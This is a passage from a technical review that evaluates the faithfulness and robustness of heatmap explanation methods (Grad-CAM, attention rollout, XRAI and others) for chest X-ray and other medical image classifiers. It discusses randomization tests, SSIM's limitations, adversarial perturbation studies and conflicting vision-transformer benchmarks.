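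Adebayo and colleagues proposed a second test, in which they shuffled the training labels, trained a new model until it had memorized the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. They gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stayed the same after this change, it did not explain how scans relate to diagnoses. In their experiments, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the model was randomized.

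To decide how much change is enough, Arun and colleagues took 50 random pairs of maps that one method had produced from the trained model for different X-rays, and used their average SSIM as the threshold. A method passes if the SSIM between its original map and the map from the fully randomized model is below that threshold. Randomizing the model should therefore change the map more than switching to another X-ray does on average.

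| SSIM after full randomization / pass mark | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.565 / 0.314, fail | 0.253 / 0.315, pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 / 0.239, fail | 0.230 / 0.212, fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 / 0.501, fail | 0.324 / 0.600, pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass |
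| XRAI | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 / 0.627, pass | 0.494 / 0.564, pass |

XRAI located disease best but failed the randomization test on both datasets. On pneumothorax, its maps from a model with random weights had an SSIM of 0.814 with its maps from the trained model. A likely reason is that XRAI cuts the X-ray into regions before ranking them, so the shapes on the map come from the image and remain when the weights change. Such a map can look right largely because it follows the anatomy. The learned weights still contributed something, since XRAI located both diseases significantly better with the trained model than with the random one. In contrast, the smoothed gradient and smoothed Integrated Gradients both located pneumonia better with random weights.

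Grad-CAM passed convincingly for pneumonia but by only 0.005 for pneumothorax. That margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the pass mark itself, which is about 0.015 if the 50 pairs varied as much as the reported standard deviation of 0.106 suggests. Guided Backpropagation passed by 0.004, and only after the last layer had been randomized. At every earlier stage it failed by scoring above the mark, so its results are more consistent with the failure that Adebayo and colleagues had reported than with a pass.

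### Two trained copies, two architectures

To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained InceptionV3 twice on the same data and measured the SSIM between the two models' maps of the same X-ray. To test reproducibility, they compared InceptionV3's maps with DenseNet-121's. The models were about equally accurate, with AUROCs on pneumothorax of 0.889 and 0.907 for the two InceptionV3 models and 0.909 for DenseNet-121. The maps were judged against two thresholds. The lower was an SSIM of 0.5, halfway between no shared structure and identical maps. The higher was the SSIM between two separately trained U-Nets (0.976) or RetinaNets (0.802).

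On pneumothorax, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM passed 0.5 for repeatability, and no method passed it for reproducibility, so Grad-CAM did not pass it on either test. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI passed 0.5 on both tests, and XRAI's repeatability of 0.836 was higher than that of the RetinaNets. The smoothed gradient was the least repeatable method on both datasets, at 0.176 and 0.270.

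These results come from only two trained copies of the model per dataset, so one unusual training run could have shifted all the scores.

### Must two good models agree?

A low repeatability score can occur because the heatmap method is unstable or because the two models relied on different things. If one copy learned to detect chest tubes and the other the rim of air, both could reach an AUROC of 0.89, but faithful maps of the two would have to differ. Arun and colleagues concede that interpretations need not be the same across models. They call some robustness "an ideal trait", but that is a preference about heatmaps and gives little evidence about their faithfulness.

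For Grad-CAM, the second cause is more likely. InceptionV3 normally has the same simple final layers as DenseNet-121, so its Grad-CAM map shows the positive part of the score at each location. If two such maps have different patterns, the positive evidence in the two models is in different cells of the grid. The method itself adds little instability, although enlarging a 10-by-10 grid does magnify small differences, as Arun and colleagues note, because one changed cell alters a large patch of the final picture. Grad-CAM's failure on repeatability therefore mostly reflects how differently two equally accurate classifiers can work.

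To separate the two causes for the other methods, one could delete the regions that the first model's map ranks highest and check whether the second model's confidence also falls. If both models' confidence falls, both relied on those regions, and a second map that does not highlight them is wrong. Arun and colleagues did not run this test.

Averages over many X-rays vary less between training runs than single maps do. Cedro and Chlebus trained each of their models with three random seeds, and the average localization score usually differed by only about 0.01 between seeds, although for Grad-CAM on some DenseNets it differed by 0.04 or 0.05. They suspect that the variation is small because they averaged over 200 images per seed. Two models can have the same average score but highlight different places on the same patient's X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) also relies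 on results pooled across many images. It acknowledges that individual maps vary with the training seed, but finds that correlations computed region by region across a dataset remain stable. An engineer can use such pooled results to audit a model, but a radiologist reading one X-ray sees only the map for that image.

### What SSIM rewards

SSIM itself complicates all of these comparisons. For a small window of two maps A and B, the score is

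SSIM = (2μAμB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1) × (2σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)

Here μ is a map's mean in the window, σ² is its variance, σAB is the covariance of the two maps, and C1 and C2 are small constants. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares pattern. If both maps are almost flat in a window, their variances are tiny and C2 dominates the second factor, which is then close to 1 whether or not the patterns match.

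Two maps with unrelated patterns can have a high or low SSIM, depending on how smooth the maps are. For example, two maps scaled from 0 to 1 might have means of 0.30 and 0.25 in some window, and a covariance of 0 because their patterns are unrelated. With the usual SSIM constants of 0.0001 and 0.0009, if both maps are smooth there, with a variance of 0.0001, the SSIM is 0.98 × 0.82, or about 0.80. If both are grainy, with a variance of 0.04, it is 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.01.

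*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that, when the means are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest for maps with no covariance, such as random speckle. Grainy methods therefore have an advantage on randomization tests, where low SSIM is good, while smooth methods have an advantage on repeatability tests, where high SSIM is good. In the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, Grad-CAM was among the methods with the highest SSIM under randomization, although they judged that it had passed.

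Binder and colleagues also found that the randomization test can rank methods in nearly the reverse order of a deletion-style test. On photographs, Guided Backpropagation did poorly when they randomized the model but clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of the image. One reason they give is that when only the upper layers are randomized, the lower layers still work. If those lower layers don't respond to a plain stretch of water, no model built on top of them will either, and a faithful map should show little relevance there. This objection is weaker against Arun and colleagues, who judged the maps after randomizing every layer, but the problem with noise applies fully to their test.

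Blank areas affect SSIM even more, because the formula gives exactly 1 wherever both maps are zero. A U-Net leaves most of an X-ray blank because a pneumothorax is small. If two U-Nets left the same 95% of windows empty and their maps had nothing in common in the rest, their SSIM would still be about 0.95. The higher pass mark used by Arun and colleagues, 0.976, may therefore reflect empty background more than matching outlines.

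A fixed pass mark of 0.5 is also unfair because some methods produce more similar maps for different patients than others do. On pneumothorax, XRAI maps of different patients have an average SSIM of 0.631, which is already above the mark. XRAI's repeatability there was 0.643, so two models' maps of the same patient were barely more alike than one model's maps of two different patients. XRAI was repeatable on pneumonia, where it scored 0.836, compared with an average of 0.646 for different patients. For the plain gradient, the average for different patients is 0.239, so its repeatability could have reached 0.45, a substantial gain over unrelated X-rays, and still have failed.

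Any comparison between attention-based maps and Grad-CAM needs the same correction, including the Munich team's repeatability scores of 0.57 for TMME and 0.12 for Grad-CAM on a ViT. If TMME maps of unrelated patients had an SSIM of 0.5, most of TMME's lead would come from the general resemblance among its maps, whereas an SSIM of 0.1 would mean the lead reflected better repeatability. Grad-CAM's 0.12 is easier to interpret because smoothness and blank background could only have raised it.

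### Randomizing models with attention-based maps

There is little evidence that attention-based maps depend on what a medical model has learned. Chapagai and colleagues' check of a chest X-ray ViT used Grad-CAM instead. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) tested attention-based maps on a very small ViT with no class token. He replaced all the weights at once instead of layer by layer, and compared the maps from before and after on 28 images, four from each of seven medical datasets, one of which contains chest X-rays.

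| Similarity after full randomization | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |

Gradient attention rollout failed completely when judged by cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the values in two maps. It passed when judged by how the maps ranked the patches, since an overlap of 0.10 is what chance would give. Cosine similarity is misleading for nearly uniform maps. For example, a map with values 1.0 and 1.1 and another with 1.1 and 1.0 rank their two patches in opposite order, yet their cosine is 0.995. Plain attention rollout kept the most of its original ranking, with about a quarter of its top patches unchanged, but 28 images are too few to draw firm conclusions from the differences.

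*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) tested its own attention-based maps on photographs by applying cascading randomization to a ViT's attention modules, and reports that the maps deteriorated, as they should. Nobody seems to have published a cascading test of attention rollout or TMME on chest X-rays. Rollout doesn't use the class score, so randomizing the output layer, the first step of the cascade, would leave its map unchanged even though the model's predictions became meaningless. A TMME map would normally change at this step, because its gradients pass through the output layer.

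## Small changes to the X-ray: do the map and the prediction move together

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the X-ray very slightly. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for the heatmap in such tests. It should change when the prediction changes substantially (sensitivity) and stay the same when the prediction does (robustness).

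The team trained two CNNs, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152, on CheXpert to detect five findings, then tested seven gradient-based methods on them using 202 frontal X-rays. Changes that are usually too small for people to see made all seven methods violate both requirements.

### Prediction-saliency correlation

Zhang and colleagues proposed the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) to measure how closely changes in the map follow changes in the prediction. PSC is the Pearson correlation, across X-rays, between how much the prediction changed and how much the map changed. It is close to +1 if the maps change most for the X-rays whose predictions change most, and 0 if the two changes are unrelated. They count values above 0.5 as high.

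They measure both changes by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical sets of proportions and 1 for sets that don't overlap. A probability of 67.1% for atelectasis gives the proportions 0.671 (present) and 0.329 (absent). The divergence is about 0.40 if that probability falls to 2% and about 0.004 if it falls to 60%. Dividing a heatmap's values by their total turns them into proportions, so the divergence depends on where the heat lies but not on how strong the map is overall.

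### Flipping the prediction while the map stays

For the sensitivity test, the team used optimization techniques from adversarial attacks, which search for tiny pixel changes that make a model fail. They looked for a change to each X-ray that would flip the prediction, from "present" to "absent" or the reverse, while leaving the heatmap unchanged.

Changing the X-rays lowered the AUROC, averaged over the five findings, from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the model and the heatmap method. At an AUROC of 0.01, nearly every X-ray with the finding scores lower than nearly every X-ray without it. The maps from before and after the change still had an average SSIM of at least 0.76. On one X-ray, DenseNet-121's probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2% while all the maps still highlighted similar regions. The highest PSC was about 0.25.

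The table gives the average SSIMs from this test and from the robustness test described below. Each cell lists ResNet-152 first and DenseNet-121 second.

| Method | Prediction flipped: SSIM with original map | Prediction kept: SSIM with original map | Prediction kept: SSIM with target map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Plain gradient × image | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
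| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

In a very simple model, a prediction can flip while the map stays the same. Suppose the model takes a 320-by-320 X-ray with pixel values from 0 to 1, multiplies each of the 102,400 pixels by a weight of either +0.005 or −0.005, and adds up the results. If someone darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01, the score falls by 102,400 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5.12, which is enough to lower the predicted probability from 0.93 to 0.07.

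The plain gradient of this model is its list of weights, so the gradient map describes the model perfectly but doesn't change with the image. Multiplying the gradient by the image gives a map whose values add up exactly to the score. When the score falls, this map changes by only 0.00005 in each pixel, which is too little to see. A map can therefore fail the sensitivity test while describing the model correctly, but a clinician still can't rely on it to warn of a bad prediction.

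Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 can also hide a change in the prediction, because the displayed map leaves out negative cells. A fall in probability from 67.1% to 2% lowers both the score z and the average cell of the class activation map by 4.6, but the displayed map doesn't show decreases in cells that were already negative. In the earlier 2-by-2 example, if the three negative cells fall from −0.25 to −1.5, z falls from 0.35 to −0.59 and the prediction switches from "present" to "absent", while the map still shows a single warm cell of 1.75. A map that kept the negative cells and used a fixed colour scale would show the change, although the score already shows it.

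It is also debatable whether an SSIM of 0.76 means that a map stayed the same. In *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin images, faint random noise produced Grad-CAM maps with an average SSIM of 0.758 to the originals. A quarter of the images fell below 0.7, the study's cutoff for instability. By that standard, DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps changed noticeably when the predictions flipped. However, Arun and colleagues found average SSIMs of only 0.44 and 0.54 between Grad-CAM maps of different patients, so the DenseNet-121 maps still resembled the originals far more than unrelated maps would. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different models and images.

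### Moving the map while the prediction stays

For the robustness test, the team instead searched for a tiny change to the X-ray that would pull the heatmap towards a square in the top right corner without changing the prediction. The AUROC stayed at 0.88, but the maps' SSIM with the originals fell to between 0.32 and 0.54, and most maps closely resembled the target square. The team reached similar conclusions in both tests with a third CNN on MRI scans of brain tumours.

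Grad-CAM's maps moved least towards the target map, reaching an SSIM of 0.65 with it, while every other method averaged about 0.82 or more over the two CNNs. But Grad-CAM also had the lowest SSIM with its original maps, at 0.32, below what Arun and colleagues found for different patients. The attack evidently destroyed the original map without fully producing the square. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM's coarse grid cannot easily produce sharp edges. Its low SSIM with the target is therefore weak evidence that it resists manipulation.

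The highest PSC in this test was about 0.12, but PSC adds little to the AUROC and SSIM figures, which are better evidence of what went wrong. A correlation is informative only when both quantities vary, and each experiment kept the change in either the map or the prediction small by design. When the predictions hardly change, the changes in the maps have almost nothing to correlate with. Even an ideal map would score poorly in that case, because the correlation would be undefined if the map never changed.

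Zhang and colleagues also warn that heatmaps made by different methods can agree on the same X-ray and still all be unfaithful to the prediction. A hospital therefore can't guard against unfaithful heatmaps just by displaying three kinds instead of one.

### A vendor's prototype and two readers

These attacks used the internal details of the models, which vendors normally keep secret. To test whether this secrecy protects a model, the team used three models of their own to alter X-rays, then ran the altered images through a commercial vendor's research prototype. This can work because changes that fool one chest X-ray model may also fool others, a risk described in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026).

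The prototype's average AUROC over four findings fell by 8.6%, while its own heatmaps kept an SSIM above 0.88. These averages don't establish the team's conclusion that the maps may be irrelevant to the prototype's output. The fall in AUROC was modest, so many predictions may have barely changed, and their maps should have stayed the same. The relevant maps are those for the X-rays whose predictions did change. The paper shows four such cases, in which the probability changed a lot and the map changed only slightly. They prove that the problem can occur in a vendor's system, but not how often it does.

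Two radiologists then tried to spot the altered X-rays. They first practised on 150 labelled pairs, then judged 270 new pairs, each with one original and one altered image. The reader with two years of postdoctoral experience in chest imaging identified the altered image in 63 pairs (23.3%), and the one with 15 years of experience did so in 121 (44.8%).

These results are strange, because a reader who had to choose one image from each pair would get about 135 right by guessing. Chance would rarely move that total by more than about 16, so it can't explain a score of 63. The paper doesn't say whether the readers could abstain. If they could, they may have seen no difference in many of the pairs they didn't get right. If they had to choose, the less experienced reader must have noticed some difference and usually mistaken the altered image for the original.

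Zhang and colleagues suggest that experience helps radiologists spot the changes. But the more experienced reader also scored below 50%, so the comparison can't support this without the number of wrong choices and abstentions. The study does show that neither reader could reliably pick out the altered image, even with the original beside it, which they would not have in a clinic.

### How much optimized changes reveal about ordinary ones

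Zhang and colleagues define robustness in terms of random changes that leave the image's content intact, but they tested it with changes designed to move the map. In the simple model above, the designed change lowered the score by 5.12. If each pixel's value instead rises or falls by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only about 0.016. The attacks show that some combinations of pixel changes can move the map, but not that a scanner is likely to produce one.

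Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested both ordinary and optimized changes. Their three datasets contained skin images, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. For the ordinary changes, they lowered the contrast, compressed the images as JPEG files or added speckle, a grainy noise. For the optimized changes, they altered each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, aiming to reduce the highest values in the map while keeping the predicted class.

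The table shows results for Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 with skin images. The accuracy for the optimized change comes from the 100 attacked images, and the other accuracies come from the whole test set. The model's accuracy on unaltered images was 0.92.

| Change to the skin images | Model's accuracy | Grad-CAM's SSIM with original map |
|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | 0.74 | 0.64 |
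| Speckle | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Optimized, same predicted class | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Lower contrast barely affected accuracy or the maps, while JPEG compression and speckle harmed both. On average, these results roughly meet the two requirements, but averages can't show whether the maps that moved belonged to the predictions that changed. Only the optimized change clearly separated the map from the predicted class. Repetto and colleagues, however, report that heatmaps resist ordinary noise poorly on all three datasets.

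On the children's chest X-rays, the optimized change reduced Grad-CAM's SSIM to 0.33 on DenseNet-121 and 0.41 on another CNN, ResNet-50. However, this change had to preserve only the predicted class, not the probability. If the predicted probability of pneumonia fell from 99% to 55%, the prediction would count as unchanged, but a faithful map might well have to look different.

The smoothed gradient did much better on the same X-rays, with SSIMs from 0.64 to 0.93 across four CNNs, and Repetto and colleagues consider it the most robust method for CNNs. But Zhang and colleagues could pull its maps towards their square almost as easily as those of most other methods. A map that survives one attack may still be unstable, because the search may have missed a change that would have worked. The smoothed gradient was also the least repeatable method when Arun and colleagues retrained their models.

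Some robustness tests don't change the X-ray. *CF-CAM* (2025) added noise to the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to compute its weights. Grad-CAM's SSIM was around 0.2, the worst of four related methods. This may help developers choose a method, but a different scanner or a patient who moves changes the image, and the gradients change only as a result.

Differences in positioning need a separate test. If a patient stands two centimetres further to the left, the highlighted area of a good map should move by the same distance. SSIM compares the same pixels in both maps, so it would score this correct shift as a loss of similarity unless researchers realigned the maps first. Zhang and colleagues leave variations in patients and imaging settings to future work.

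The optimized attacks matter most when someone has a reason to deceive. Repetto and colleagues point out that a manipulated map can make a biased model look clinically sound to an auditor. For example, a seller whose pneumothorax model relies on chest tubes could submit slightly altered test images whose maps highlight the edge of the lung. An auditor who chose the images independently would be much harder to mislead.

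Using a more robust model may partly fix unstable heatmaps. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compared maps before and after an adversarial attack on chest X-rays and two other kinds of medical image. In the simplest network, which was also the most robust, both the performance and the maps changed little. However, the evidence about the maps is only example images. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* also reports that chest X-ray models can remain partly vulnerable even after training on adversarial examples.

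### Attention-based maps under small changes

All seven methods that Zhang and colleagues tested were gradient-based, and all their models with known designs were CNNs. The main stability results for attention-based maps on chest X-rays come from *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, by a team in Warsaw. Their ViT for COVID-19 and other lung infections had an accuracy of 0.954. They scored three methods on 300 images:

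- attention rollout, merging the heads by their maximum and discarding the lowest 99% of the values
- Chefer's relevance method
- LIME, which alters parts of the image many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses

The team's faithfulness score is the correlation between the heat in randomly removed regions and the model's output. Their "sensitivity" score measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better. It corresponds to what Zhang and colleagues call robustness. Their complexity score is the share of the map above a threshold.

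| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Attention rollout | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Chefer's relevance method | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Attention rollout and the relevance method were about equally steady, and both were much steadier than LIME. The relevance method's faithfulness was 0.22 for healthy X-rays and 0.20 for other infections, but only 0.07 for COVID-19. The team suspects COVID-19 predictions are harder to explain because the disease looks so much like others.

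Rollout's faithfulness score provides no clear evidence that its maps are faithful to the model. Rollout produces the same map for every class, so the Warsaw team ignored the sign of its correlations, reasoning that a negative one might reflect faithfulness to another class. But this makes every score positive, even for a map unrelated to the model. If the signed correlations were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.125, their absolute values would average 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, which are the figures the team reports.

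Steadiness means little by itself, as the team's comparison of ways to merge the attention heads shows. Averaging the heads, as in the original rollout method, gave the steadiest rollout maps, with a score of 0.06. But these maps had a complexity of 0.93 because they highlighted almost the entire X-ray, and a map like that can't change much when the image does.

The study didn't include Grad-CAM, so it can't show which family of explanation methods is steadier. It also used only one ViT, as *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* points out. It measured steadiness only under minor perturbations and didn't test whether the maps changed when a prediction flipped.

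Repetto and colleagues attacked two newer methods on transformers. AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the attention layers to the pixels. LibraGrad, which the team combined with Grad-CAM++, corrects how gradients flow through a transformer. On a ViT reading the children's chest X-rays, SSIM after the attack was 0.92 for AttnLRP and 0.27 for LibraGrad. Their second measure, which compares where the heat lies after slight blurring, was also higher for AttnLRP, at 0.90 against 0.58. So the choice of method matters as much on transformers as on CNNs. Neither method builds its map directly from attention weights, so the results don't apply to attention rollout or TMME.

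Outside medicine, *Hybrid framework for image forgery detection and robustness against adversarial attacks* shows one example of an adversarial change shifting a ViT's attention from the relevant regions of a picture to the background. Something similar may be possible with medical images. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) found that unnoticeable changes to a medical image could make a ViT's internal representation match that of a different image. Attention weights depend on such representations, but the study did not examine attention maps.

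Attention rollout gives one map for all findings, so it cannot meet both of Zhang and colleagues' requirements when a tiny change to the X-ray flips the prediction for pneumothorax but not the one for an enlarged heart. TMME gives a separate map for each finding, so it could in principle meet both.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an adversarial test of attention rollout or TMME on chest X-rays, or measured whether either map changes when a small alteration flips the prediction. The Munich study measured TMME's advantage over Grad-CAM by removing patches and retraining models, which doesn't test whether the map and the prediction change together.

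## Two vision transformer studies with opposite rankings

The Munich team found that TMME explained a chest X-ray ViT better than Grad-CAM did, but they tested only one type of pretraining and one way of filling in removed patches. Two 2025 studies of other medical images compared models with different pretraining. Chung and colleagues found Grad-CAM clearly worse than attention-based maps, but in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker found it consistently better.

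Neither study used chest X-rays, but both used the standard ViTs and heatmap methods that chest X-ray researchers also use, and one dataset in the first study consists of bone X-rays. Whatever caused their opposite rankings could therefore affect chest X-ray results too.

### Maps compared with experts' boxes

Chung and colleagues trained ViTs on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting colon polyps, tumours in breast MRI, inflammation where the oesophagus meets the stomach, and abnormalities such as fractures in bone X-rays. For each task, medical experts drew boxes around the disease on 50 images. The team compared these boxes with three maps: Grad-CAM on the last attention layer, last-layer attention, and Chefer's relevance method.

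The ViT design was always the same, but training started from four sets of weights. One set was random, and the other three came from pretraining on everyday photographs. In supervised pretraining, the model learns to name the object in each photograph. DINO uses no labels and trains the model to give matching outputs for different views of the same photograph. MAE trains the model to fill in hidden parts of each photograph.

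The table shows the results for bone X-rays. Each cell lists Grad-CAM, last-layer attention and the relevance method, in that order.

| Starting weights | Model's accuracy | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2% | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.18 / 0.19 / 0.20 |
| Supervised | 80.6% | 0.56 / 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.36 / 0.47 / 0.56 |
| DINO | 81.0% | 0.78 / 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.35 / 0.41 / 0.52 |
| MAE | 82.2% | 0.30 / 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.18 / 0.35 / 0.39 |

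The relevance method had the highest IoU in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and starting weights, and last-layer attention had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM in 15. All the exceptions were models that started from random weights.

Grad-CAM often did much worse than the other maps. With supervised pretraining, its hottest point fell inside the box on 28 of the 50 bone X-rays, compared with 47 for each of the other maps. On breast MRI it never hit the tumour, while attention hit it 15 times and the relevance method 14 times. Attention and the relevance method differed much less. Chung and colleagues recommend attention for finding the single most important point, but its lead in hit rate is often only one to three images out of 50.

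Their IoU is unusual because it compares two boxes, the expert's and the tightest one around the hottest 5% of the map's pixels. One hot patch in a far corner can stretch the map's box across most of the image, so scattered maps score very badly. Every map also scores badly on small lesions, because its box must contain at least 5% of the image, or about 2,500 pixels at 224 by 224. If the expert's box has 625 pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.25. This may partly explain why no method scored above 0.08 on breast MRI.

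Large boxes cause the opposite problem. On the oesophagus images, the model trained from random weights was right only 69% of the time, yet its attention map had a hit rate of 0.98 and its Grad-CAM map 0.88, higher than for any pretrained model. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that boxes on these images and on the bone X-rays often include a lot of healthy tissue, which inflates the scores, and they recommend using outlines instead in future work. These flaws affect the size of the scores more than the ranking, since Grad-CAM scored lower than the relevance method on both measures for all 12 pretrained models.

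### Maps tested by their effect on the model

Barekatain and Glocker compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout by deletion and insertion, without expert marks, on 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images. For insertion, unlike deletion, a larger area under the curve is better.

The paper tests four pretrained transformers: a standard ViT, DeiT (which learned partly by imitating a CNN), a ViT pretrained with DINO, and Swin, which computes attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. Its tables don't support its statement that Grad-CAM "consistently outperforms" gradient attention rollout across all four. Each cell below gives Grad-CAM first and rollout second.

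| Test | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, deletion (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.60 |
| Blood cells, insertion (higher is better) | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, deletion (lower is better) | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, insertion (higher is better) | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

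Grad-CAM did better in every test on DeiT and DINO. On the standard ViT and Swin, rollout had the better deletion score on both datasets, by a large margin on blood cells. Grad-CAM scored better in ten of the 16 comparisons, rollout scored better in five, and one was a tie. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so differences of 0.02 on 117 ultrasound images may well be noise.

As with the Munich tests, the two areas allow a rough comparison with chance. A random ranking should make them about equal, so a map is informative if its insertion area is clearly larger than its deletion area. Grad-CAM on DINO passes easily, with 0.75 and 0.27 on blood cells. On Swin, however, Grad-CAM scored 0.52 for insertion and 0.82 for deletion, which is worse than chance: the pixels it ranked highest mattered less than the others. The same was true of Grad-CAM on the standard ViT. (This assumes that both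 tests used similar replacements for missing pixels, which the paper does not specify.)

Rollout on the standard ViT was close to chance on both datasets, so its better deletion score there doesn't mean it explained the model well. The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's, namely that Grad-CAM was informative on DINO and, to a lesser extent, on DeiT.

### Why the rankings differ

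The two studies tested different attention-based maps, but this difference seems unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Grad-CAM is the only method they have in common, so both results could be right if the relevance method is better than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM is better than gradient attention rollout. But gradient attention rollout closely resembles TMME, which did almost as well as the relevance method on photographs.

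A more promising explanation for the opposite rankings is that the two studies may have used different versions of Grad-CAM. Chung and colleagues used Chefer and colleagues' version, which uses attention weights as feature maps. Barekatain and Glocker say only that they used "a selected transformer layer".

This omission is common. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that had explicitly adapted the method, while 101 cited only methods designed for CNNs. Yet a standard ViT has 12 layers, and Wall and colleagues list six places in each layer that could supply the feature maps and two ways of weighting them, which makes 144 possible heatmaps for one image and one class.

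They computed such maps for a photograph of a dog. Some highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. An inverted map would produce worse-than-chance scores like those of Grad-CAM on Swin. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last layer, where token-based maps could be nearly blank. Having so many options also lets researchers pick the most convincing map, deliberately or not, without readers being able to tell.

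Wall and colleagues are particularly concerned about the version of Grad-CAM that Chung and colleagues used, because Chefer and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their own relevance method, justified it only as "the best way we found" to apply Grad-CAM. A method that outperforms this version might not outperform others.

Layer choice also matters for methods that combine several layers, such as rollout and TMME. On photographs, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) got the best IoU for its own heatmap method by using eight of a ViT's 12 layers. Using all 12 lowered the IoU by 23%, which the paper attributes to noise from the early layers.

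The studies also differed in that Chung and colleagues measured plausibility and Barekatain and Glocker measured faithfulness. *Benchmarking Explainable AI Methods for Vision Transformer-based Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis* (Cascone, Campiglia and colleagues, 2026) found that a map's accuracy in locating disease was partly independent of its reliability, so a map could rank first on one and last on the other.

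However, Chefer and colleagues had tested the same version of Grad-CAM both ways on photographs, and it came last of these four maps each time:

| Map | Accuracy while deleting the hottest pixels (lower is better) | IoU with object outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance method | 17.0 | 0.62 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 0.55 |
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 0.41 |

If this holds for medical images, Chung and colleagues would probably have ranked Grad-CAM low even with a deletion test. That again suggests, but does not prove, that the rankings differ mainly because the studies used different versions of Grad-CAM. However, Chapagai and colleagues built Grad-CAM from patch tokens instead of attention weights and still found that it explained their chest X-ray ViT poorly. To settle the question, someone would have to run several versions of Grad-CAM and the relevance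 method on the same chest X-ray model.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining strongly affected Grad-CAM's performance in both studies. Chung and colleagues provide clearer evidence of this because they kept the model's design fixed. On bone X-rays, the three pretrained models were about equally accurate (81% to 82%), but Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.78 with DINO, 0.56 with supervised pretraining and 0.30 with MAE. A team that tested only one of these models could have judged Grad-CAM reasonably good or poor on ViTs, depending on the pretraining.

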